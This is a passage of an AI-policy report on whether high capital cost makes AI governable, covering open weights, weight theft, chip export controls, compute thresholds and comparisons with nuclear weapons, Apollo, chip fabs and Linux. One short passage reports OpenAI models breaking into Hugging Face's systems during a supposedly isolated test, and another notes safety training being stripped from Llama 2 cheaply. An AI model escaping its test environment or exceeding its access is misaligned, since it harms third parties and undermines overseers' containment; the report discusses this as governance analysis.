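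The estimate of the lag in general capability is harder to update, because K3 and GLM-5.3 attracted attention mostly for their cyber skills. The lag also varies a lot around its four-month average. It depends on when a few companies choose to publish, and it can fall to zero on one test while remaining long on another.

Open weights spread a capability without lowering its first-copy cost. The leading open models come from companies with a lot of money, such as Alibaba, or with investors willing to supply it, such as Moonshot. These companies had to pay for chips, staff and experiments like any other developer, though some may have saved money by distilling. Everyone who downloads their models benefits from that spending and depends on it continuing. Meta used to lead in publishing weights, and Chinese companies now do. If they decided to sell access only, as most American developers do,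 a follower would keep the models it had already downloaded but would need another way to get the next ones.

### Stealing weights

Stealing the file that contains a model's weights would give a follower the whole capability at once, including skills that the developer has never offered to the public. The thief avoids the cost of training and does not have to wait for algorithms to improve or for anyone to publish. Getting past the developer's security may take a skilled organisation and a long time, so the cost of theft depends on how well the developer protects the file and cannot be calculated from the cost of training. A model that cost $500 million to train is no harder to copy than one that cost $5 million if both are on the same badly protected server.

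Even with help from its spies, the Soviet Union had to build the reactors and factories that a bomb requires. Someone who steals an AI model needs only the software to run it and enough suitable chips, and a single server may be enough to run one copy.

A thief can also train a stolen model further but does not get the developer's later improvements, and at the current pace a better model appears within months. To remain at the frontier, the thief would have to keep stealing new models or build a research organisation that could continue developing the model, though a single theft is enough for someone who wants one specific capability.

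## Whether high capital cost makes AI governable

A government that wants to limit who has an AI capability can target the facilities that create it or the copies that exist afterwards. Copies are cheap and easy to hide, so most proposals focus on the facilities. The argument is that high cost leaves only a few actors, and that those few need large physical sites, which a government can find. It can then count what they have and restrict what they do with it.

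The evidence for the first step is good at the frontier. Belfield expected regulators to have only five to ten companies to watch worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Belfield's conclusion depends on more compute continuing to produce better models, and he accepts that it would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient algorithms or could train across many small sites.

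High cost alone is not enough for the other two steps. Steelworks are expensive, but dozens of countries have them, so no government could control the world's supply. ASML needs few factories and little equipment of its own, yet its exports are among the best points of control in the chip industry because no other company makes EUV machines. High cost helps a regulator most when there are few suppliers.

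### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They say that regulators can detect compute, measure it and exclude people from it, and that a few companies dominate its supply. They rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. Belfield, Heim and Pilz all worked on this paper, so their other papers in this section are not independent support for it.

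Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium. Rockets are another useful comparison, because they are also expensive and governments have also tried to stop their spread.

| | AI compute | Fissile material | Large rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a regulator detect it? | Large sites yes, what they are computing no | Radiation yes, small enrichment plants often not | Launches yes, workshops often not |
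| Can it exclude people? | Yes, while the owner cooperates | Yes, until a state has its own plant | Partly, because others can copy the hardware |
| Can it measure it? | Chips and their speed | Mass and enrichment | Payload and range |
| How many suppliers? | One to three at several stages | 6 to 59 for each controlled item | Many |

A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and in 2023 only about 140 data centres in the world were in the 100-megawatt class. Satellites can find buildings of that size, but most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and an image of the roof does not show what the chips inside are doing. Rockets are easier to observe in use because infrared satellites detect every launch. AI chips are also harder to detect at a border than uranium, which gives off radiation, because a crate of them looks like any other electronics. But a gigawatt data centre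 would be much harder to hide than the enrichment plant at Fordow, which gas centrifuges let Iran build inside a mountain and which other governments revealed only in 2009.

It is easier to deny people access to compute than to rockets or published information. A chip can do only so much work at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect a user. Published information offers no such control, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Rockets fall in between. North Korea obtained Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt, took them apart and built its own, which nobody can do with an advanced chip.

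A limit on compute can look as exact as a limit on plutonium or missiles, but it goes out of date sooner. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and the main agreement on missile exports is strictest on rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Both numbers have lasted for decades because the physics does not change. In AI, each arithmetic operation yields more capability every year.

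Supply concentration is the clearest way in which AI is easier to govern than nuclear technology. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while several stages of the AI supply chain have one to three. This concentration could change, and Sastry and colleagues present it only as a fact about the current market.

They also concede that nuclear controls took decades to build and grew mostly out of crises. They think the lack of an obvious nuclear equivalent to releasing model weights is another significant weakness of the comparison. They rate a trained model low for ease of detection and measurement, and only medium for ease of exclusion.

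### Export controls on chips and tools

The United States has tried to control AI through its hardware since October 2022, when it banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most useful for AI and restricted the equipment for making them. The ban has largely ended direct sales. In August 2026 Nvidia said its revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chinese developers have still obtained the chips, mainly through smuggling and renting.

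Estimates of chip smuggling are poor, and accounts of its scale differ widely. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls it large-scale and says it undermines the controls. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the diversion being seen as small, calls it insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

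In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), which was summarising American coverage. At 2022 prices, that sum would buy roughly 40,000 H100s with their servers and networks. DeepSeek trained V3 on about a twentieth as many chips, while Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the charges are accurate, a single smuggling operation could supply a serious developer but make little difference to the overall balance of computing power between the US and China.

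Renting chips was simpler, because the export controls covered their sale but largely not their remote use. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company says it complies with export law.

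On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of AI chips to foreign data centres that rent computing power to other companies (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It took effect three days later (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia or about 20 other places access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". They also need a licence to send most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. American companies that file reports are exempt.

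The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = about 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

At the limit of 750 H100s, a company could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training in about five months, but Grok 4's training would take 37 years. The limit therefore blocks frontier training but still allows a company behind the frontier to train a good model. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a company that rented from several unlinked ones might be able to stay below the limit at each.

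The rule may also weaken the regulator's control, because some customers who can no longer rent chips will smuggle them or turn to Chinese ones. A provider that rents out chips can check its customers and cut off their access. Smuggling removes both of these controls. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying chips to China strengthens the incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement.

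Congress was considering further measures in late 2026. The Senate had put three into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Match Act would target the point where supply is most concentrated by pressing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to know where their advanced chips are, through inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip itself. CSET found the signal to be the cheapest method, according to Infobae.

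The semiconductor industry's trade association called the location requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, though it has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology. Tracking would show that a chip had gone missing but would not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before they could connect. Sastry and colleagues discussed a similar idea and called it highly speculative, because nobody had proved that it was feasible or robust. They also warned that an attacker could use it to disable computing infrastructure.

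Despite these controls, Chinese developers have released models that trail the American leaders by months, so the controls have not kept advanced AI out of China. They may have lengthened the lag, but nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips.

### Training-compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. California's law on frontier models, passed the same year, also uses 10^26 and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

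A threshold in FLOP is indirectly a threshold in dollars. If an H100 runs at 30% of its peak of 990 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the thresholds correspond to these costs:

| Threshold | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 94,000 | $0.2 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.4 million | $19 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 94 million | $190 million |

Only a large company or a government could pay for a training run at the highest threshold, while many university departments could afford one at the lowest. The order set a low limit for biological models because specialised models can be dangerous without being expensive. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. For such models, cost does not reduce the number of developers a regulator has to watch.

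Compute thresholds go out of date quickly. DeepSeek-V3 is a better model than GPT-4, but its main training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25, while GPT-4's took about 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that once required 10^25 FLOP requires only a tenth of that after 1.3 years. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more developers and make the rule more expensive to enforce. Even an unchanged threshold covers more models as developers spend more, and some of those models will be well behind the frontier and fairly harmless.

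Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute thresholds at least once a year. They regard compute as a first filter for choosing which models to test, because a regulator can know it before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's capabilities.

### The access effect and the performance effect

If capabilities keep getting cheaper, control through capital looks temporary. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, accept the premise but argue that it has two consequences. They describe the performance of a model as the result of two conversions:

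Performance = A(H(investment))

Hardware efficiency (H) is the number of operations a dollar buys, and it improves as chips get cheaper. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the performance gained from those operations, and it improves with better algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less to reach, which is called the access effect. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvement also lets a developer with a fixed budget reach higher performance, which is called the performance effect.

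Suppose one company can spend $500 million on a training run, another $50 million and an individual $5,000. The first company discovers a new capability. The second reaches it later, and eventually so does the individual, but by then the first company has newer capabilities. Each capability spreads to more people over time, while the newest ones stay with the biggest spenders. In practice, the leaders also widen the gap by increasing their budgets and keeping their best algorithms secret.

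Regulators can therefore watch the biggest spenders to see which dangerous capabilities are coming, which gives society some time to prepare. The amount of time depends on how others catch up. A follower with $5 million would need one to four years to train a model like Grok 4, but open-weight developers have matched some frontier capabilities within months.

A lead protects other people when its holder can use the better model for defence. In computer security, a leading developer could find flaws in widely used software and have them fixed before weaker models are good enough to exploit them. But the fixes only protect organisations that install them, so a six-month lead does little for a hospital that has not updated its software for two years. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. They also note that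 the AI-run attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

For other capabilities, the absolute level matters more than the gap between leaders and followers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the risk arises when that skill becomes widely available, however far ahead the leaders are. The same is true of a model that its developer cannot control. A lead also stops offering protection when performance reaches a ceiling, because followers catch up. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has brought almost no advantage since.

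The performance effect is therefore a good argument only against the claim that cheap training will soon end the leaders' dominance. Where a lead gives no protection, Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may have to control other inputs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Inference scaling and distributed training

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that thresholds on training miss a growing source of capability. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each task. He offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

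Effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference compute

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used about 700 times as much inference (2 ÷ 0.7 = 2.9 orders of magnitude). It would then match models above the EU's threshold while remaining far below it. Someone could pay for the extra inference on only a few important tasks. Regulators could try to include inference in the threshold, but they would then have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself.

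Ord notes that many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a point. His scenario also assumed that pre-training had stalled near GPT-4's level, and Grok 3 later used about 20 times as much compute as GPT-4. The problem he identified remains, because the thresholds have not changed to address it. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the EU's rule, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

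Expensive inference also helps regulators. If a model is dangerous only when it computes for a long time, anyone who steals or downloads its weights still has to pay for that computation. Ord expects both stolen and open weights to matter less in that case. He also expects a new model to have less immediate impact, because if each task takes a hundred times more inference, the developer's chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. But the cost of achieving a given result has been falling 5- to 13-fold a year, so this protection would not last long for any particular capability.

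Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and judged that companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them, but that none was adequate against a capable state running its own model. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

Developers may also be able to divide a training run among many smaller sites. This is difficult with ordinary pre-training because the chips constantly exchange updates. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the progress in reasoning models, needs fewer exchanges between devices. Inference is even easier to divide among sites.

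Spreading a training run across many sites would make it harder to find frontier developers by looking for the largest buildings or power connections. The run would still need as many chips, and might need more because the connections between sites are slower. A regulator that tracked chips from the factory would still know who had bought them, so distributed training strengthens the case for regulating the chip supply chain instead of individual sites.

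### Private concentration and public control

A few companies are easier to regulate than many, but governments still have to regulate them. The companies have money for lobbying and know far more about their models than any official does. Sastry and colleagues warn that the companies may capture the regulator, and that a licensing system meant for safety could protect them from competitors.

Events in 2026 showed that a government can have great power over concentrated AI but may choose to use little of it. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and businesses and governments in allied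 countries lost access without warning. The order worked at once because the company ran the models in data centres it could control. But it was very blunt, and it gave control to one government rather than to the public in all the countries that depended on the models.

In July, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test that OpenAI believed was isolated. The authorities knew who OpenAI was and could have found its data centres, but that did not prevent the intrusion. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models to the public and too little to how companies deploy and contain them.

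In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

The EU has gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the Commission's influence over them depends on their wanting to sell in Europe.

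### What capital cost can govern

High capital cost gives governments some control over who leads in AI. A frontier developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, and a state that controls those suppliers can delay a rival or make it pay more. That control is strongest over the next generation of models, which nobody has trained yet.

Capital also limits how widely anyone can deploy a model. A million agents working on long requests would need about 240,000 Blackwell chips, which a regulator that tracked chips could hardly miss. But the limit in the November export rule equals about 330 Blackwell chips, which could run some 1,400 such agents or 55,000 ordinary chat sessions at once. That capacity is far too small to replace a country's workforce but is probably more than enough for a criminal group.

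Once a developer has published a model's weights, the cost of creating the model no longer limits who can run it. Running Kimi K3 takes about ten Blackwell chips, and smaller models need one or none. Users can also remove the safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. The developer cannot recall the copies, and an export rule aimed at clusters of hundreds of chips does not cover someone running a model on a single server. A government that wants to use the concentration of AI development to control such a model has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

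## How AI scores when its capital intensity is coded

The best-known schemes that code technologies by cost do not give AI a single score. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer both treat cost as one attribute among several. Each describes one future in which AI stays expensive and scarce and another in which it becomes cheap and common. Scoring the attributes numerically shows that both descriptions can be true at once, because a new frontier model costs far more than a two-year-old capability.

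### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on two things. One is financial intensity, the money it takes to buy or build the technology. The other is organisational capital, the capacity to change how a force recruits, trains and fights. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Albert Chavez's review of the book describes several of its cases, which fit the theory as follows:

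| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies dropped out or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Few states built them, and many relied on an American alliance |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

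Horowitz's financial intensity measures what an adopter pays, so it is closer to replication cost than to first-copy cost. It can also change over time. He expects nuclear weapons to become cheaper to acquire as information spreads and more scientists gain experience, and he notes that a state can build up a nuclear programme gradually.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He considered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, and compared it with electricity and the combustion engine rather than with any weapon. He argued that training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of computing hardware, which is a barrier to entry, but that the trained algorithm is software and can spread easily. An armed drone that flies itself could look exactly like one with a remote pilot, since the difference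 is in the code.

He argued that if military AI draws on commercial AI, it should spread fast and a lead should be hard to keep. He thought the space race was a poor comparison for that case, because two governments ran it for national purposes. He preferred the competition among many countries over steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century. If the important uses are purely military, or if computing stays too expensive for companies in most countries, he thought AI should spread slowly, mainly through trade, agreements between governments or espionage.

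Eight years later, parts of both scenarios have come true. Commercial demand drives the technology and open-weight models spread quickly, but frontier training runs have become more expensive and two countries hold most of the computing power. Horowitz thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore might become leaders or fast followers. He also expected that running a trained algorithm would take far less computing power than training it, which is true for one user but much less so for a company serving a hundred million users.

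A code based only on cost leaves out half of his theory. An air force run by fighter pilots may be slow to adopt systems that make pilots less important, however cheap those systems are.

### Vermeer's four questions

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares four technologies on attributes that affect how well governments can control them. A "dual use" technology has both civilian and military uses.

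| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to compete in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer does not add a column for AI, but he describes three ways it could develop and matches each to a precedent. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, he thinks parts of nuclear governance could work. AI that poses little risk could follow the internet, where private bodies set most of the standards. The hardest case is AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop. He warns against copying the American controls on encryption, which probably slowed its spread but failed to stop motivated users and damaged the software industry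 and computer security. Genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on limits among themselves, seems to him a better model.

His table gives a clear result if AI is coded at two stages. Making a new frontier model is risky, dual-use and expensive, and it depends on chips that a government can track, so it matches nuclear technology on all four questions. Using a capability already available as open weights is also risky and dual-use, but it has low barriers and no physical asset that is easy to control, so it matches encryption on all four. Both matches look closer than they are because yes-or-no questions hide how high a barrier is.

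Other recent comparisons also avoid relying on a single analogue. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology on risk, the Industrial Revolution on economic effects, and earlier computing on continuity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and groups them by the governance problem they address, but does not score the technologies on cost.

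Hatz also argues against relying on similarity scores. A comparison can be useful because the two cases differ, for instance when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. It can also supply concepts such as deterrence, or make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. This is a good defence of the nuclear analogy in policy debates, but predicting how many actors will have a capability requires cases that resemble AI in the ways that affect its spread.

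### Scoring AI and four other technologies

The scores in this exercise are illustrative. They run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a more concentrated technology. The four costs use a logarithmic scale, on which $1,000 or less scores 0 and $100 billion or more scores 1:

Cost score = (log₁₀ of the cost in dollars − 3) ÷ 8

Each tenfold increase in cost therefore adds 0.125. The number of holders also uses a logarithmic scale, running from 1 for a single holder to 0 for a million or more:

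Holder score = 1 − (log₁₀ of the number of holders ÷ 6)

Rounded to one decimal place, the scores are:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Leading-edge fab | Linux | New frontier model | Two-year-old AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-copy cost | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cost of a further copy | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of use | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
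| Replication cost | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Number of holders | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

**First-copy cost.** The Manhattan Project cost $30–50 billion in today's money and Apollo about $191 billion. A fab costs about $29 billion, and developing its process may cost as much again. Linus Torvalds began Linux, a free operating system, as a student in 1991, and $40,000 is a guess at the value of his time and equipment. The score for the new frontier model uses the cost of Grok 4's final training run, $500 million. The two-year-old capability gets the same score because GPT-4.5's training run cost about $390 million, and the cost of the first copy does not change over time.

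**Cost of a further copy.** Wartime operating costs averaged about $130 million per atomic bomb, or over $2 billion in today's money. Later bombs would have been cheaper, so the score is based on an assumed $400 million. Another Moon landing needed a new rocket and spacecraft, costing very roughly $3 billion in today's money. A second fab costs almost as much as the first. Copying Linux or a model's weights costs almost nothing.

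**Cost of use.** This is the least a holder must spend to use the technology. Each use of a bomb or a Moon rocket destroys it, so their scores are the same as in the row above. Using a fab requires a chip design, which cost about $80 million in 2018. Linux runs on a cheap computer. Running a large open model near the frontier takes about $400,000 of chips. If the cost of using a given capability falls 5- to 13-fold a year, that amount would drop to between $2,400 and $16,000 after two years.

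**Replication cost.** A second country could have saved perhaps half the cost of the Manhattan Project by building only one type of plant. NASA's return to the Moon, at the $6.6 billion a year it proposed in 2019, would cost about $100 billion over fifteen years. A new chipmaker has to buy the plant and learn the process for itself. A rival trying to match a new frontier model must pay for a final training run and research costing several times as much, $2–5 billion in total. Linux and the two-year-old AI capability score 0 because anyone can download them, assuming that some developer has published a model with that capability.

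Frontier AI has five to ten holders, the companies that build frontier models. By comparison, nine states have nuclear weapons, one has landed people on the Moon, and three companies make leading-edge chips. Practically anyone can have Linux or a published model.

### How the closest analogue changes

The similarity between two technologies is 1 minus the average difference between their scores:

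Similarity = 1 − (sum of the five absolute differences ÷ 5)

For a new frontier model and the Manhattan Project, the calculation is:

1 − (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.70

Each technology's weight is its similarity divided by the sum of all four similarities. The weight is how much attention a forecaster would give to that technology's history.

| | Similarity to new frontier model | Weight | Similarity to two-year-old capability | Weight |
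|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.70 | 28% | 0.36 | 20% |
| Leading-edge fab | 0.66 | 27% | 0.28 | 16% |
| Apollo | 0.62 | 25% | 0.24 | 14% |
| Linux | 0.50 | 20% | 0.88 | 50% |

The closest analogue changes from the Manhattan Project to Linux, but the analogues' weights are nearly equal for a new frontier model, so they give a forecaster little guidance. A new model can be copied for free, like Linux, but it is expensive to reproduce and has few makers, like an atomic bomb.

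These weights also make poor forecasts. A forecaster could calculate the weights from the four costs alone, then predict the number of holders from the weighted average of the other technologies' holder scores. This method predicts about 100 makers of frontier models, when there are five to ten, and about 1,200 holders of a two-year-old capability that anyone can download. It gives too much weight to poor matches, and three of the four technologies in the comparison are concentrated. A formula that gave poor matches less weight would do better on these two cases, but the forecaster would have chosen it after seeing the answers.

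### Testing the scores

Dropping any single attribute leaves the Manhattan Project first or joint first for a new frontier model and Linux first for the old capability. Dropping two can change the result:

| Change | Closest to new frontier model | Closest to two-year-old capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Manhattan Project 0.70, Linux 0.50 | Linux 0.88, Manhattan Project 0.36 |
| Drop first-copy cost | Manhattan Project 0.68, Linux 0.50 | Linux 0.98, Manhattan Project 0.25 |
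| Drop cost of a further copy | Manhattan Project and fab 0.80, Linux 0.38 | Linux 0.85, Manhattan Project 0.38 |
| Drop cost of use | Manhattan Project 0.73, Linux 0.45 | Linux 0.88, Manhattan Project 0.35 |
| Drop replication cost | Manhattan Project 0.65, Linux 0.58 | Linux 0.85, Manhattan Project 0.43 |
| Drop number of holders | Manhattan Project 0.65, Linux 0.60 | Linux 0.85, Manhattan Project 0.40 |
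| Drop replication cost and number of holders | Linux 0.73, Manhattan Project 0.57 | Linux 0.80, Manhattan Project 0.50 |
| Use total capex as first-copy cost | Manhattan Project and fab 0.72, Linux 0.44 | Linux 0.82, Manhattan Project 0.38 |

The similarity between a new frontier model and the bomb therefore depends on replication cost and the number of holders. There is a good reason to drop the number of holders, because many forecasters are trying to predict it and including it assumes part of the answer. Without it, the Manhattan Project leads Linux by only 0.05.

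Replacing Grok 4's $500 million with the hyperscalers' planned capex of about $730 billion raises AI's first-copy score from 0.7 to 1.0. This overstates the cost of a first copy but changes the similarities little. The fab is now as similar to AI as the Manhattan Project is. If a rival also had to match the capex, raising the replication-cost score to 1.0, the fab would be the most similar, at 0.76. The two were already close. Even with AI's original scores, they would tie if another bomb cost $2 billion instead of $400 million.

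Changing the age of the capability from two years to six months matters much more. If a developer has published a comparable model within six months, a user needs $110,000–180,000 of chips, which perhaps 100,000 organisations could afford. Linux is still the closest analogue, at 0.80 against 0.44 for the Manhattan Project. If nobody has published one, a rival must still spend around a billion dollars, and the Manhattan Project leads by 0.72 to 0.52. The first case is more likely because open models lag by about four months on average.

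Falling costs alone lower scores slowly on this scale. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects any expensive capability to become ten times cheaper in about 12 months. That would lower a cost score by only 0.06 in six months and 0.25 in two years, while publishing the weights lowers the replication score to zero at once. If nobody published weights, a two-year-old capability would cost roughly $30–70 million to reproduce, and a few hundred organisations might do so. Linux would then lead by just 0.64 to 0.60.

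The choice of scale also affects the result. On a linear scale from zero to $100 billion, Grok 4's run would score 0.005. A new frontier model would then have a similarity of 0.99 to Linux on the four costs and 0.86 to the Manhattan Project. The logarithmic scale is better for this purpose, because a university department could take part at $5,000 but not at $500 million. But a coder who cared only about national budgets could defend the linear scale.

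The choice of technologies also matters. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, while the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* used nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. None of the four technologies in this exercise was both expensive to create and free to copy, but the result of the Human Genome Project was. The project took 13 years and cost the equivalent of $400 million a year, according to Levin and Maas, and anyone can download the result. If it is scored at 0.8 for first-copy cost and 0 for everything else, its similarity to the two-year-old capability is 0.96, compared with 0.88 for Linux.

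The firmest result is that a capability resembles freely available software once someone has published a good enough model. A new frontier model resembles a concentrated technology as long as the comparison uses a logarithmic scale and includes either replication cost or the number of holders. The scores are not enough to determine whether such a model is more like the atomic bomb or a chip fab. To classify a six-month-old capability, a forecaster also needs to know whether an open model has matched it.

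### One score or a score for each stage

Averaging the two columns to get a single score for AI would mislead anyone asking who will build the next frontier model. The averages are 0.7 for first-copy cost, 0 for a further copy, 0.2 for use, 0.4 for replication and 0.45 for holders. They make Linux the closest analogue, at 0.69 against 0.55 for the Manhattan Project. The averaged holder score corresponds to about 2,000 holders, far too many for the makers of frontier models and far too few for the users of a published one.

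The case for a single score is that it leaves the coder less freedom and keeps people who disagree arguing about the same number. With separate stages, a coder can make AI look like the atomic bomb by scoring a model on the day of its release, or like Linux by waiting until an open model appears. Each extra stage also needs its own scores, many of them guesses, and there are only a few older technologies to check them against.

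Separate scores are still the better choice for AI, because the difference between the stages is larger than any plausible error in the scores. The forecaster can limit the freedom this gives by using the question to choose the stage before scoring anything. The first column applies to questions about who could train the most capable model in 2028, and the second to questions about who could use today's capabilities in 2028. Hatz notes that the most relevant nuclear analogy may change faster than researchers can publish, which is another reason to date each score.

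The older technologies should also get separate scores for making and using them. Like AI, semiconductors would get very different scores for the two, while the scores for nuclear weapons would barely change.
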